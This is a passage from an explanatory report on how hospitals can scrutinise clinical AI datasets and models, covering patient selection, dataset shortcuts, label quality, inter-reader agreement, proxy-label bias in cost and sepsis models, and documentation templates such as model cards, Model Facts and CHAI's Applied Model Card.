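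The sites' own quality ratings offer little help. Kaggle gives every dataset a usability score, and Chicco, Fabris and Jurman (2025), in *The Venus score for the assessment of the quality and trustworthiness*, worked out its weights from datasets that were missing only one item. A subtitle, tags, a cover image and a description account for about 41% of the score. They call all four unscientific, although a description may contain real information. A statement of the data's origin accounts for only about 6%, and Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found that it could be as vague as "uses internet sources".

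They think companies are unlikely to build clinical products from open datasets alone, so these problems probably affect research models more than the products a hospital buys. But a hospital cannot confirm this unless the vendor names its sources. If a vendor used a public dataset, a usable answer includes the original dataset's name and version, where the vendor obtained it, and any changes. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) shows how simple this can be. Its makers state that the dataset comes entirely from MIMIC-CXR, explain how the two differ, and publish the code for the conversion.

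### Which patients got in

Inclusion rules show whether the test was easier than real practice. In the review of dental X-ray AI, nearly all the research teams had excluded poor-quality images. Dentists cannot do that when treating patients, so the models are likely to be less accurate in a dental practice than the published figures suggest. A usable answer therefore gives the number of images excluded for each reason.

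Where patients sought care also affects the mix of cases in a dataset. Datasets from gum-disease clinics contain more disease than those from general practice, which have few severe cases. A model's accuracy depends on this mix, so two equally good models can have different accuracies because their test sets included different patients.

### Sites, devices and dates

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research teams reported models that could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated the kind of data these teams had used. The X-rays of people with COVID-19 came from an online collection of 408 images from 262 patients, gathered from scientific papers and websites. The X-rays of people without it came from ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 images from 30,805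 patients at one American hospital.

Any consistent difference between the two collections was therefore also a difference between patients with and without COVID-19, so a model could succeed by recognising the collection. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but has nothing to do with the disease.

DeGrave and colleagues found that their models did very well on held-out X-rays from the same two collections, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. To find out why, they mapped which parts of each image most influenced the prediction. These often included the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, because their style differed between the collections. Pasting in a letter from a COVID-19 image raised the predicted odds of disease, and swapping letters had a greater effect than swapping random patches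 of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds, which suggests that the models were using the patient's position too.

Counting the images by source and diagnosis would have exposed the flaw before anyone trained a model. One collection had 408 images, all with COVID-19, and the other had 112,120, all without it. A developer could have described the data as more than 112,000 X-rays from varied sources, which would be true but would hide the problem.

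Models trained on the Spanish X-rays also performed well on images from the same dataset and badly on images from elsewhere, although the dataset was expected to be better because its images with and without COVID-19 came from the same region. The images without COVID-19 came from one hospital, those with it came from a wider group of hospitals, and the two sets covered different periods. A reviewer therefore needs the number of patients with and without the disease for each hospital, scanner and period.

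A good result at a new hospital does not rule out shortcuts. Models trained to detect COVID-19 from X-rays used patients' positions in ways that still worked on a second dataset. Neural networks could also identify a patient's sex from X-rays in both datasets, so if more men than women had COVID-19 in each, a model could score better by using sex, without detecting any disease.

Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed studies of COVID-19 models for chest X-rays and CT scans. According to a summary in *The Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Imaging of COVID-19 Patients*, none of the models was robust and reproducible enough for routine clinical use, for reasons that included biased datasets and insufficient validation.

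Information about devices and dates is often missing even from well-known datasets. *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets* (Wen, Khan and colleagues, 2021) examined 21 freely available datasets. Only 12 gave the device used to take the images and only eight gave the period of collection, although 20 had a known year of publication. Images can be much older than the publication year suggests. One dataset released in 2018 used images from an atlas published in 2000.

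### Which groups, and how many cases

Makers of skin cancer datasets may also record little about the patients. Dermatologists often describe skin with the Fitzpatrick scale, from type I (palest) to type VI (darkest). Wen and colleagues found that skin type was recorded for 2.1% of 106,950 images and ethnicity for 1.3%. Three datasets, with 2,436 images in total, gave skin type either for each image or as an overall figure. Ten of those images showed type V skin and one showed type VI.

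More recent evidence suggests slow progress. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway*, a review of reviews published in March 2026, identified 35 public datasets, three of which included skin tone. A review of reviews can miss recent datasets, so current reporting may be somewhat better. The gap matters for patients because leading models trained mostly on fair skin performed significantly worse on darker skin, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*.

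Demographic figures must also describe the data that the developers used. A South Korean skin dataset has age, sex and ethnicity figures for 2,201 images, but the public can download only 240 of these at full size, and there are no separate figures for those 240. A vendor can leave a similar gap by describing the patients in its whole dataset but not those in the test set.

Even accurate totals for each group are not enough to judge how well a model's sensitivity has been measured in that group. Suppose a test set of 5,000 patients includes 100 from a particular subgroup. Ten of the 100 have the disease, and the model detects eight of them. Its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease that it detects, is 80% in this subgroup. That figure depends only on the ten patients with the disease, so one more missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

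Statisticians describe this uncertainty with a confidence interval. For small samples, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.8), n is the number of people with the disease (10), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 49% to 94%, so the model might miss half of the cases in this subgroup, or only about one in 17. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 55% to 105%, which is impossible because sensitivity cannot exceed 100%. If the model had found 80 of 100 cases, the sensitivity would still be 80%, but the Wilson interval would be narrower, at 71% to 87%.

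A document must give the number of cases in each subgroup of the test set. From the fact that a subgroup makes up 2% of 5,000 patients, a reader can work out that it has 100 members, but not that only ten have the disease. Cases must also be counted by patient, because the formula for the confidence interval assumes that results are independent. Ten images from four patients would provide less information than the interval implies.

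### Missing values and missing groups

A useful answer to a question about missing values includes how many there are, which groups they occur in and why they are missing. Alderman and colleagues note that records of underserved patients are more likely to be incomplete. A developer who drops every incomplete record may therefore remove a larger share of these patients than of others, and an overall figure such as "5% missing" would not show this difference.

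Developers who fill in missing values can cause leakage. If they replace a missing blood pressure reading with the average for the whole dataset, the test patients' readings influence the training data. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a 2026 review, recommends calculating replacement values from the training data alone.

Alderman and colleagues describe several ways that groups can be hidden in or absent from a dataset without appearing as missing values. Dataset makers may merge small groups into "other" or "mixed", or remove people who do not fit a category, such as patients whose gender is neither male nor female. They may count women and older people separately but never older women. People who could not get to a hospital have no record in its database, so the counts can be complete and correct without including them.

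A model can use a characteristic even if the records omit it. Alderman and colleagues cite evidence that models can infer race without being trained to. A model may therefore treat groups differently when its developers have no data to check whether it does. A reviewer can compare the dataset with independent figures on who lives in the area or has the disease, and ask the vendor to explain any large difference.

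The images may also contain things that nobody listed. EMBED is a public dataset of 398,458 mammograms from six types of scanner. Its original release did not indicate which images showed breast implants or the small markers that staff stick to the skin, either of which a model might use as a shortcut. It flagged images taken with extra compression of part of the breast, but missed many. *Radio-opaque artefacts in digital mammography* (2024) reports that researchers labelled 22,012 of the images by hand and found implants in 8% and circular skin markers in 22%. They had chosen many of these images with a model's help to find more examples, so the percentages do not show how common such features are in the whole dataset.

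### Detailed counts and privacy

The counts that a reviewer needs can also help someone identify a patient. Reporting ten cases in a subgroup of 100 may be harmless, but if the makers divide them further by hospital, sex and age, some entries will describe one person. A local reader might recognise that person and learn the diagnosis. Makers can leave out small counts, but a reader could recover them by subtracting the other counts from the total. Makers can also combine small groups, but then a reviewer cannot tell how the model performs in each.

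Wen and colleagues warn that removing identifiable images, such as those showing faces or recognisable tattoos, can make a skin dataset less representative. This matters for skin cancer because the disease often occurs on the face.

One solution is to give different readers different levels of detail. Anyone can read the description of MIMIC-CXR-JPG, but researchers who want the X-rays must sign an agreement not to share them or try to identify patients. A vendor could similarly publish broad age bands and show a hospital committee the exact counts in confidence. Privacy is a much weaker reason to withhold the total number of patients, the scanner models or the method of splitting the data, since these details seldom help anyone identify a patient.

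## Questions about how the labels were made

The number of pneumonia cases in a dataset depends on who or what decided which patients had pneumonia. Alderman and colleagues recommend that dataset makers flag labels at high risk of bias and explain who chose the labels, what they called them and how they produced them. None of the five common templates has an explicit item on labelling bias, so a reviewer may have to ask the vendor.

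### Where labels come from

Clinical labels have six main sources. The table shows what a reviewer needs to know about each.

| Source | Who or what assigned the label, and from what information? | How many readings, and how did the makers settle conflicts? | When was the label fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reading | Readers' specialty and experience; image alone or with the patient's notes | Readers per case; majority vote, discussion or a senior reader | During care, or later for the dataset |
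| Text mining of reports | Program and version; which parts of the report | Checks against the images as well as the reports; treatment of "possible pneumonia" | When the doctor wrote the report |
| Billing codes | Which codes count, and who entered them | Checks against full patient records | Usually after the patient went home |
| Laboratory or pathology results | Test and cut-off; which patients had the test | Repeat tests; number of pathologists | When staff took the sample, or when the result arrived |
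| Later outcomes | Hospital record or death register | Conflicts between sources; patients lost to follow-up | At the end of a stated period |
| Language models | Model, version and instructions; which notes it received | Repeated runs; checks by people | Date of the notes and date of the run |

Even experts need a rule to follow when they label images. MURA is a public dataset of 40,561 X-ray images of the arm, hand and shoulder from Stanford Hospital. Radiologists there marked each study "normal" or "abnormal" while writing their usual reports, and the paper describing the dataset did not define "abnormal". Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, relabelled 714 cases without seeing the original labels. The Stanford radiologists had marked 92% of the cases with fractures as abnormal, but only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease. The Stanford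 team suggested privately that many radiologists had taken "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age. The dataset doesn't include ages, so users can't check this.

MURA's developers reviewed 100 studies labeled abnormal and listed joint disease among the findings, which gave the impression that the labels covered it. The missed cases were among the studies labeled normal, which they did not review. A reviewer should therefore ask whether a check of the labels included negative ones.

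Adding readers helps, but how a team uses them also matters. In *Multi-task Learning for Chest X-ray Abnormality Classification on Noisy Labels* (2019), two radiologists with more than 15 years' experience re-read 565 chest X-rays from a cancer screening trial. The researchers treated the original labels as a third reader and tested their model against the majority view. They also identified the images on which the readers agreed. Those images have more dependable labels but are also easier to classify, so a reviewer should ask whether a reported accuracy includes the disputed cases.

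Hospitals use billing codes to claim payment, and coding habits can change for reasons unrelated to patients' health. Dutta and colleagues describe a study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts from Epic's model. The study used billing codes to identify sepsis, and they warn that staff who were watching for the condition may have recorded more mild cases. That would lower the death rate among recorded cases even if treatment had not improved.

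Labels based on laboratory results, such as a raised troponin level after a heart attack, depend less on judgement. But doctors mostly order these tests for patients they already suspect of having the disease. If a dataset's makers label every untested patient as healthy, some of those patients may have undiagnosed disease.

Later outcomes, such as death within 30 days, are easy to define, but treatment affects them. If an alarm leads a doctor to save a patient's life, the record shows a survivor and the alarm counts as false.

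### Agreement between readers

Inter-reader agreement is the extent to which people who label the same cases independently give the same answers. The percentage of cases on which they agree is a poor measure for rare diseases, because two readers who nearly always answer "no" will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

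Expected agreement is how often the readers would agree by chance, given how often each answers "yes". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two radiologists read the same 100 X-rays for pneumonia. Both find it in 10 and both rule it out in 80, so they agree on 90%. Each also finds it in five where the other does not. Each therefore says "yes" 15% of the time, so by chance they would both say "yes" in 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of cases and both say "no" in 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25%. The agreement expected by chance is the sum, 74.5%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61.

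Now suppose pneumonia is rarer. Both radiologists find it in one X-ray, both rule it out in 89, and they disagree on ten as before. They still agree on 90%, but expected agreement is now 0.06² + 0.94² = 88.7%, and kappa is only 0.11. A vendor could truthfully report "90% agreement" in either case.

Kappa measures agreement between readers, who can agree and still be wrong. Two radiologists may both miss a tumour if the image is too poor to show it. Reviewers should also ask whether the dataset's makers calculated kappa before the readers discussed their disagreements, since a figure calculated afterwards would partly reflect the discussion. Cohen's kappa is for two readers, and larger groups need a related statistic such as Fleiss' kappa.

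### What label errors do to a test score

Errors in the test labels can make a good model look bad. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the labels have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The labels are then positive for 90 of the patients with the disease and wrongly positive for 45 of the 900 without it. A model that is always right would be positive for only 90 of these 135 patients, so its sensitivity measured against the labels would be about 67%.

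| | Label positive | Label negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease; model positive | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No disease; model negative | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The model's output matches 90 of the 135 positive labels, so its measured sensitivity is about 67%, although it has found every patient with the disease. Its measured specificity is 855/865, or about 99%.

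A worse model could score higher on this test. A model that had learned every labelling error from its training data would score 100% on both measures, even though it would miss ten patients with the disease and raise 45 false alarms.

For a model that is always right, the general formula is:

measured sensitivity = p × Se / (p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp))

Here p is the prevalence (the share of patients with the disease), and Se and Sp are the labels' sensitivity and specificity. With the same labels, the measured sensitivity would be 95% at a prevalence of 50%, but only 15% at 1%. Labels good enough for testing a model on a common condition can therefore be useless for testing it on a rare one.

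The formula also gives the positive predictive value, the share of positive labels that are correct. An expert can estimate it by re-reading a random sample of the cases labelled positive. If it is low, developers can still train on the flawed labels but test on a smaller set that experts have carefully labelled, as Oakden-Rayner recommends. MURA took a similar approach, with three radiologists voting on each of 207 test cases.

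### Chest X-ray labels taken from reports

A program, rather than radiologists, labeled the 112,120 images in ChestX-ray14, a collection that many COVID-19 researchers used. The program searched the original radiology reports for words linked to 14 findings and tried to exclude statements that a finding was absent. The dataset's information page said the labels "are expected to have accuracy >90%".

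Oakden-Rayner took 50 random images for each label and judged only whether each image showed the labelled finding. The dataset's makers had not defined the labels, so Oakden-Rayner used two standards. The permissive one accepted any image that could plausibly show the finding, and the stricter one was closer to clinical practice. The table gives the percentage of positive labels that were correct.

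| Finding | Makers' estimate | Re-reading, permissive | Re-reading, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Atelectasis (partial lung collapse) | 99% | 80% | 50% |
| Fluid around the lung | 93% | 74% | 70% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Pneumonia | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| Fibrosis (scarring) | none | 46% | 26% |
| Emphysema (damaged air sacs) | none | 14% | 10% |

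The makers based their estimates on how well the program worked on another dataset. But even when the program extracts a report's contents correctly, the labels may not describe the image, because radiologists leave out findings that the referring doctor already knows about or doesn't need. A whole report may read "no change compared to previous".

The emphysema labels were unreliable because "emphysema" can mean either a lung disease or air trapped under the skin (subcutaneous emphysema). In 86% of the images with that label, the patient had the subcutaneous kind. A model that always recognised emphysema of the lungs would therefore have a measured sensitivity of only about 14% against these labels. The sample was small, but the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval is still only 26%.

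The pneumothorax labels look much better, but about 80% of those images showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. In many of them, the lung no longer looked collapsed. A model could therefore score well by recognising drains, and it might then miss untreated patients, who need help most. Among images without a drain, only 60% of the labels were correct, although that figure is probably based on about ten images.

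The statement about accuracy could even have been true. Each finding is uncommon, so nearly all images are negative for it, and a label can be right for more than 90% of images even when most of its positives are wrong. A reviewer who reads "90% accurate" should ask what share of the positive labels are correct.

Oakden-Rayner read the images alone and without the patients' notes. The images were of reduced quality, and the heart often appeared completely white, so some of the disputed labels may have been right. The permissive standard allows for part of this, and another team's work also suggests problems with the original labels. That team made its own labels for some of the images, and radiologists' readings matched the new labels better than the original labels did. Neither study fully describes the cases that the program missed.

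Later datasets dealt with some of these problems. *CheXpert* (2019), with 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford, added an "uncertain" category. It also states that pneumonia is a clinical diagnosis and that its pneumonia label covers images that suggest the disease. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* applies two text-mining programs to the reports, so users can see where the programs differ. But agreement between the programs does not prove that a label fits the image, since both work from the same report.

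*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that two radiologists checked the labels of 120 images from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR against their own readings. Each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. The sample is small, and the researchers attribute some of the disagreement to image quality, but the result gives little reason to think that only ChestX-ray14 has this problem.

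Asking whether anyone had compared the labels with the images would have exposed the fault in ChestX-ray14. Outsiders knew that the labels came from reports, but nobody had published an answer. They could check the labels themselves because the images were public and a radiologist was willing to look at 700 of them. A hospital that buys a commercial product can rarely make this comparison.

### Health cost as a label for health need

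A proxy label can be recorded accurately and still mislead, because it measures something other than what its users care about. The best-known case is an algorithm that American health systems and insurers use to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

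Obermeyer and colleagues had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. They also had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and its label, which was each patient's total medical spending in the year for which it predicted risk. The algorithm predicted this spending well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, spending averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

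But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital selected patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons, including difficulty in reaching care, mistrust and discrimination. A score that predicted cost accurately therefore underestimated Black patients' needs relative to those of white patients. The developer had left race out of the inputs, but this did not prevent the bias because it came from the label.

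To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained new models on the same patients and changed only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the 3% of patients with the highest scores when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The second model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

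In a separate simulation, the team replaced healthier white patients above the original algorithm's cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the margin. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The two calculations aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a better label would only partly close the gap.

Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%.

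Cost was a defensible label because insurance claims record it well and saving money was one aim of the programmes. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body, also judged ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted cost. But the evidence indicates that these programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, and that they increase some kinds of spending. Avoidable costs or chronic illness would have been better labels for the purpose of preventing emergencies.

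A reviewer would have needed to ask "What exactly does the model predict, and how does that differ from what we want to know?" The answer to the first part was partly public, since the actuaries' evaluation showed that the industry's models usually predicted cost. Measuring the harm required scores linked to health records, which outsiders seldom have. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that the published study did not name the algorithm or its developer, so outsiders could not look up the product's documents either.

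Hospitals may also know little about how the labels were made. The California Department of Justice (2026), which began an inquiry in 2022, wrote that many of the hospitals it questioned relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were unbiased, and generally had little insight into how vendors built them. It also cited a University of California San Francisco report of bias in an algorithm that predicted missed appointments so that staff could double-book those slots. Marginalised patients ended up double-booked more often. Missed appointments are easy to record as labels, but they may reflect poor access to transport more than low commitment.

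*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents AEquity, a method for comparing possible labels on a small sample, which could help developers catch a bad proxy before training a full model. The researchers tested it on total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions, using 1,024 patients with equal numbers from each racial group, and report that it could identify the least biased label. The method requires a dataset that contains an alternative label to compare.

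The choice of inputs also matters, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines it for the same algorithm. Living far from a specialist, for example, may predict low spending but not good health. Adding distance as an input could make a model better at predicting the spending label but worse at finding sick patients, so a reviewer should ask about inputs and labels together.

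### What counts as sepsis

University of Michigan researchers tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). They found an AUROC of 0.63, substantially worse than the developer had reported. At the alarm threshold they examined, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

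Epic had labeled sepsis cases using billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers acknowledged that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but called a definition "based on billing codes alone" imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

Billing codes are also a poor guide to when sepsis began. Hospitals want a warning before doctors notice the problem, but the first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Dutta and colleagues summarise a 2024 study in which the model's AUROC was 0.62 overall but 0.47, no better than chance, when the researchers counted only predictions made before treatment. An earlier outside study that defined sepsis by billing codes reported an AUROC of 0.83.

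Differences between hospitals matter as well. For their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues tested the first version at four health systems using the same label definition at each, so the definition can't explain why the model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. A committee that sees two conflicting results should therefore compare both the definitions and the patients.

Epic trained the second version of its sepsis model on the definition common in research, which uses clinical data. Its performance drops less than the first version's when researchers count only predictions made before doctors suspected sepsis, but the size of the drop depends on which action they treat as the first sign of suspicion. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for predictions made before sepsis.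 At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found no drop under the research definition when they counted only predictions made before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. When they used the first lactate test as the cutoff, which doctors may order because they suspect sepsis, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

The time at which sepsis starts also depends on the definition. Dutta and colleagues found that sepsis began a median of 1.7 hours after arrival under the surveillance definition, 4.1 hours under the research definition and 5.8 hours under the quality-reporting definition. An alarm three hours after arrival would come after the median onset under the surveillance definition but before it under the other two.

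Labels based on clinical data have their own weakness, because they depend partly on what doctors do. Wong and colleagues' definition required a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated counted as not having sepsis. The model's alarms might also prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which would then help to create the label that counts the alarm as correct. The researchers found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the hospitals introduced the new version, which is somewhat reassuring. But all four hospitals had already been using alarms from the old version, so the comparison can't rule out an effect that began earlier.

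The useful question is how Epic defined sepsis and when it considered sepsis to have begun. A hospital that has bought the second version of Epic's sepsis model can look for the answer in the development details Epic gives its customers. Patients and researchers elsewhere have to rely on what those customers publish.

### Labels in clinical text, and labels written by language models

Many labels for clinical notes come from billing codes or simple rules. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a datasheet for such data with some compulsory questions. Dataset makers must define each label, name the coding system, supply the instructions that annotators followed, and report how often annotators agreed and how disagreements were settled. The label definitions should include time limits and exclusions.

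Imanov and colleagues want makers who derive labels from rules or other indirect methods to justify the method and to plan to repeat their main experiments with different definitions. Dutta and colleagues did this for sepsis, and their results show how much a single definition can miss. Imanov and colleagues also propose a separate log of each labelling round and the version of the instructions used, so that a reviewer can check whether the rules changed partway through. They demonstrated their documents on 498,000 synthetic notes, which shows that the format works but not how hard it would be for a hospital to reconstruct how years of real labels were made.

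Developers can now use a language model to write the labels from the notes. This is far cheaper than employing doctors, and a language model can use context that a keyword search would miss. For example, it could probably use the surrounding words to distinguish between "emphysema" meaning damaged lungs and "emphysema" meaning air under the skin. But it can't recover a finding that the radiologist left out of the report.

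A reviewer needs the name and exact version of the model that produced the labels, the full instructions, and the types of notes it received. The dataset's makers should also report whether the model could output "uncertain" and whether repeated runs gave the same labels. They should keep the original outputs, because nobody may be able to reproduce the labels if a supplier later updates or withdraws the model.

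A discharge summary is written at the end of a stay and often includes the final diagnosis, which makes it a good source of labels. But if the developers also give that summary to the model they are testing, its input may already contain the answer. The document should list the notes used for labelling separately from those used for prediction, with the time limit for each.

People should check a sample of the labels, preferably before seeing the language model's answers, which could influence them. The dataset's makers can then report kappa between the language model and a doctor, and between two doctors. If the doctors often disagree, a low kappa for the language model may mean that the notes are ambiguous. A check by a second language model is weaker evidence, since similar models may make the same mistakes.

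Overall accuracy is again a poor guide for rare conditions. Suppose a language model labels 10,000 patients, of whom 100 have a disease, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%. It finds 95 of the 100, but also gives positive labels to 198 of the 9,900 patients without the disease. About 98% of its labels are correct, but only 95 of its 293 positive labels (32%) are. A random check of 100 patients would include about three positive labels, too few to reveal the problem. Dataset makers should therefore check positive and negative labels in separate samples and report both results.

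## What a model card adds about a clinical model

A hospital committee needs a model card as well as a datasheet, because a model can perform badly even when its data are good. The model card proposed by Mitchell and colleagues has nine sections.

| Section | What the developer reports | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, contact | The model |
| Intended use | Purposes, users, uses to avoid | Use |
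| Factors | Groups, instruments and conditions that may affect performance, and which of them the developer tested | Data |
| Metrics | Performance measures, decision thresholds, treatment of uncertainty | Behaviour |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, reasons for choosing them, processing | Data |
| Training data | The same details if possible; otherwise a minimum, such as the mix of groups | Data |
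| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Behaviour |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps to reduce them | Use |
| Caveats and recommendations | Groups missing from the test, further tests needed | Data and use |

The factors section of a model card shows gaps in testing that a table of results alone would not. In it, developers list every factor likely to affect performance and the factors they tested, and explain any difference. The card for Mitchell and colleagues' smile detector lists skin type among the likely factors but reports results only by age and gender, because no public smile dataset recorded the others. For a chest X-ray model, the untested factors might include the scanner or whether the patient was lying down.

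The metrics section explains which errors the developer measured and at what threshold, and the quantitative analyses give the results. The smile detector missed smiles more often in men as a whole than in women, and its "smiling" predictions were wrong far more often for older men than for any other group. A single accuracy figure would have hidden both patterns. In a clinical model, the equivalent errors are missed cases and false alarms, which can affect different patients.

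The results on a model card describe one version of the model. In Mitchell and colleagues' second example, the first version of a toxic-comment detector did badly on comments containing words such as "gay", but the fifth did much better. A committee should therefore check that the version on the card is the one it would install.

The template has no prompt for how the labels were made. Mitchell and colleagues left it to the dataset's documentation to cover who the annotators were, what instructions they received and how well they agreed, so a developer can complete every section of the card without mentioning any of this. The smile detector's training data entry is a single line naming part of a public dataset, which is enough for readers who can look up that dataset. The toxicity detector's data are proprietary, but its entry defines "toxic" and states that crowd workers assigned the labels.

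### What a one-line summary loses

Suppose a company trains a pneumonia detector on the imaginary chest X-ray dataset described earlier. A weak entry in the card's data section might read:

> 12,400 de-identified chest X-rays from multiple hospitals, with expert radiologist labels and a diverse patient population.

A strong entry for the same data might read:

> The dataset contains 12,400 X-rays from 8,150 adults. Of these, 10,400 came from three emergency departments between March 2019 and June 2022, and 2,000 came from version 2 of a named public dataset. The data were split by patient, with 6,520 patients for training (610 with pneumonia) and 1,630 for testing (155 with pneumonia). A program assigned the training labels by searching the radiology reports. Two radiologists re-read 200 positive and 200 negative X-rays and confirmed 164 of the positive labels and 192 of the negative ones.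 The test labels are the majority vote of three radiologists who had not seen the reports, and whose Fleiss' kappa was 0.62 before discussion. Ethnicity is missing for 18% of patients, mostly at one hospital. The full datasheet is version 1.3.

The company could defend everything in the weak entry. Radiologists wrote the reports, so it might sincerely consider labels extracted from them to be expert labels. Only the strong entry shows that about 18% of the positive training labels were wrong and that the test used a different, better reference standard. It also names the public dataset, so a reviewer can avoid reusing the same X-rays in a test meant to be independent.

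The strong entry has fewer than 120 words and would fit on a one-page card. It omits the instructions the radiologists followed and the number of pneumonia cases for each hospital and scanner, a breakdown that a reviewer would need to look for shortcuts. Those details belong in the datasheet, and the reader can use the version number to find the right one.

### The Model Facts label

A team at Duke University built a model that predicted, on admission, which patients would die in hospital. The team planned to use it to prompt early conversations about palliative care. Somebody then asked whether it could also help decide who went to intensive care.

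Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, explain why using a model's risk score to ration intensive care would be dangerous. They cite an earlier model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Hospitals had sent the patients with asthma to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. A hospital that rationed intensive care by such a score could withhold the treatment that had made their risk look low. The Duke model's one-page fact sheet, reproduced in *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, warns against this use.

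Developers, clinicians and regulatory experts at Duke designed the Model Facts label, a one-page document for clinicians who act on a model's output. It resembles food and drug labels and includes a summary, the model's mechanism, validation results, directions for use and warnings. The first example, for a sepsis model, includes instructions not to use the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation. Each hospital that adopts a model should write a new label with its own results. Sendak and colleagues did not test the label on clinicians and advised against adopting it immediately.

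The Duke Institute for Health Innovation later added fields to its label to match the 31 source attributes that US certification rules required from January 2025, as its *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* explains. In the new template, *Model Facts* (2025), developers give the location and period of the training data, the inclusion and exclusion criteria, any sensitive attributes among the inputs, and the definition of the outcome.

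The card's results table has a row for each group of patients, such as the training patients, earlier and later patients at the same hospital, and patients elsewhere. One column gives the share of alarms that are correct when the model catches 60% of cases, which means more to a doctor than an AUROC. The table has no column for the alarm threshold, although the threshold at which Epic's sepsis model caught 60% of cases varied widely between hospitals. It also leaves out the number of patients, so readers must follow a link to judge how precise the results are. The card defines the outcome label but has no field for who assigned it or whether anyone checked it.

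### The Applied Model Card

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a partnership of nearly 3,000 organisations, 75% of them from industry, according to CHAI's *Who we are*. In November 2024, CHAI (2024) published a draft of its Applied Model Card for public comment. Eight of the 19 named contributors worked for companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, and the others came from health systems, universities and CHAI. CHAI's registry page, *Applied Model Card*, still describes the card as a draft.

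The card is for buyers of finished products and for hospitals that track the AI they use. Developers describe who is in the training data, how well the data match the intended setting, and the distribution of nine characteristics, including race, language, sex and social circumstances. They also report results for usefulness, fairness and safety, and for each they interpret the results and describe the test data. The card has no field for the reference standard or the people who assigned the labels.

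A card completed from such a template covers a product from the imaging company Aidoc. The product flags head scans that may show bleeding so that radiologists read them sooner. The card lists a training period of 2015 to 2022 and more than 10,000 scans used to train, tune and validate the model. It describes the training images as "manually labeled" without identifying who labeled them, and marks the names of the hospitals and the exact size of the training data as proprietary. CHAI was still reviewing the card and presents it as an illustration, not an endorsement.

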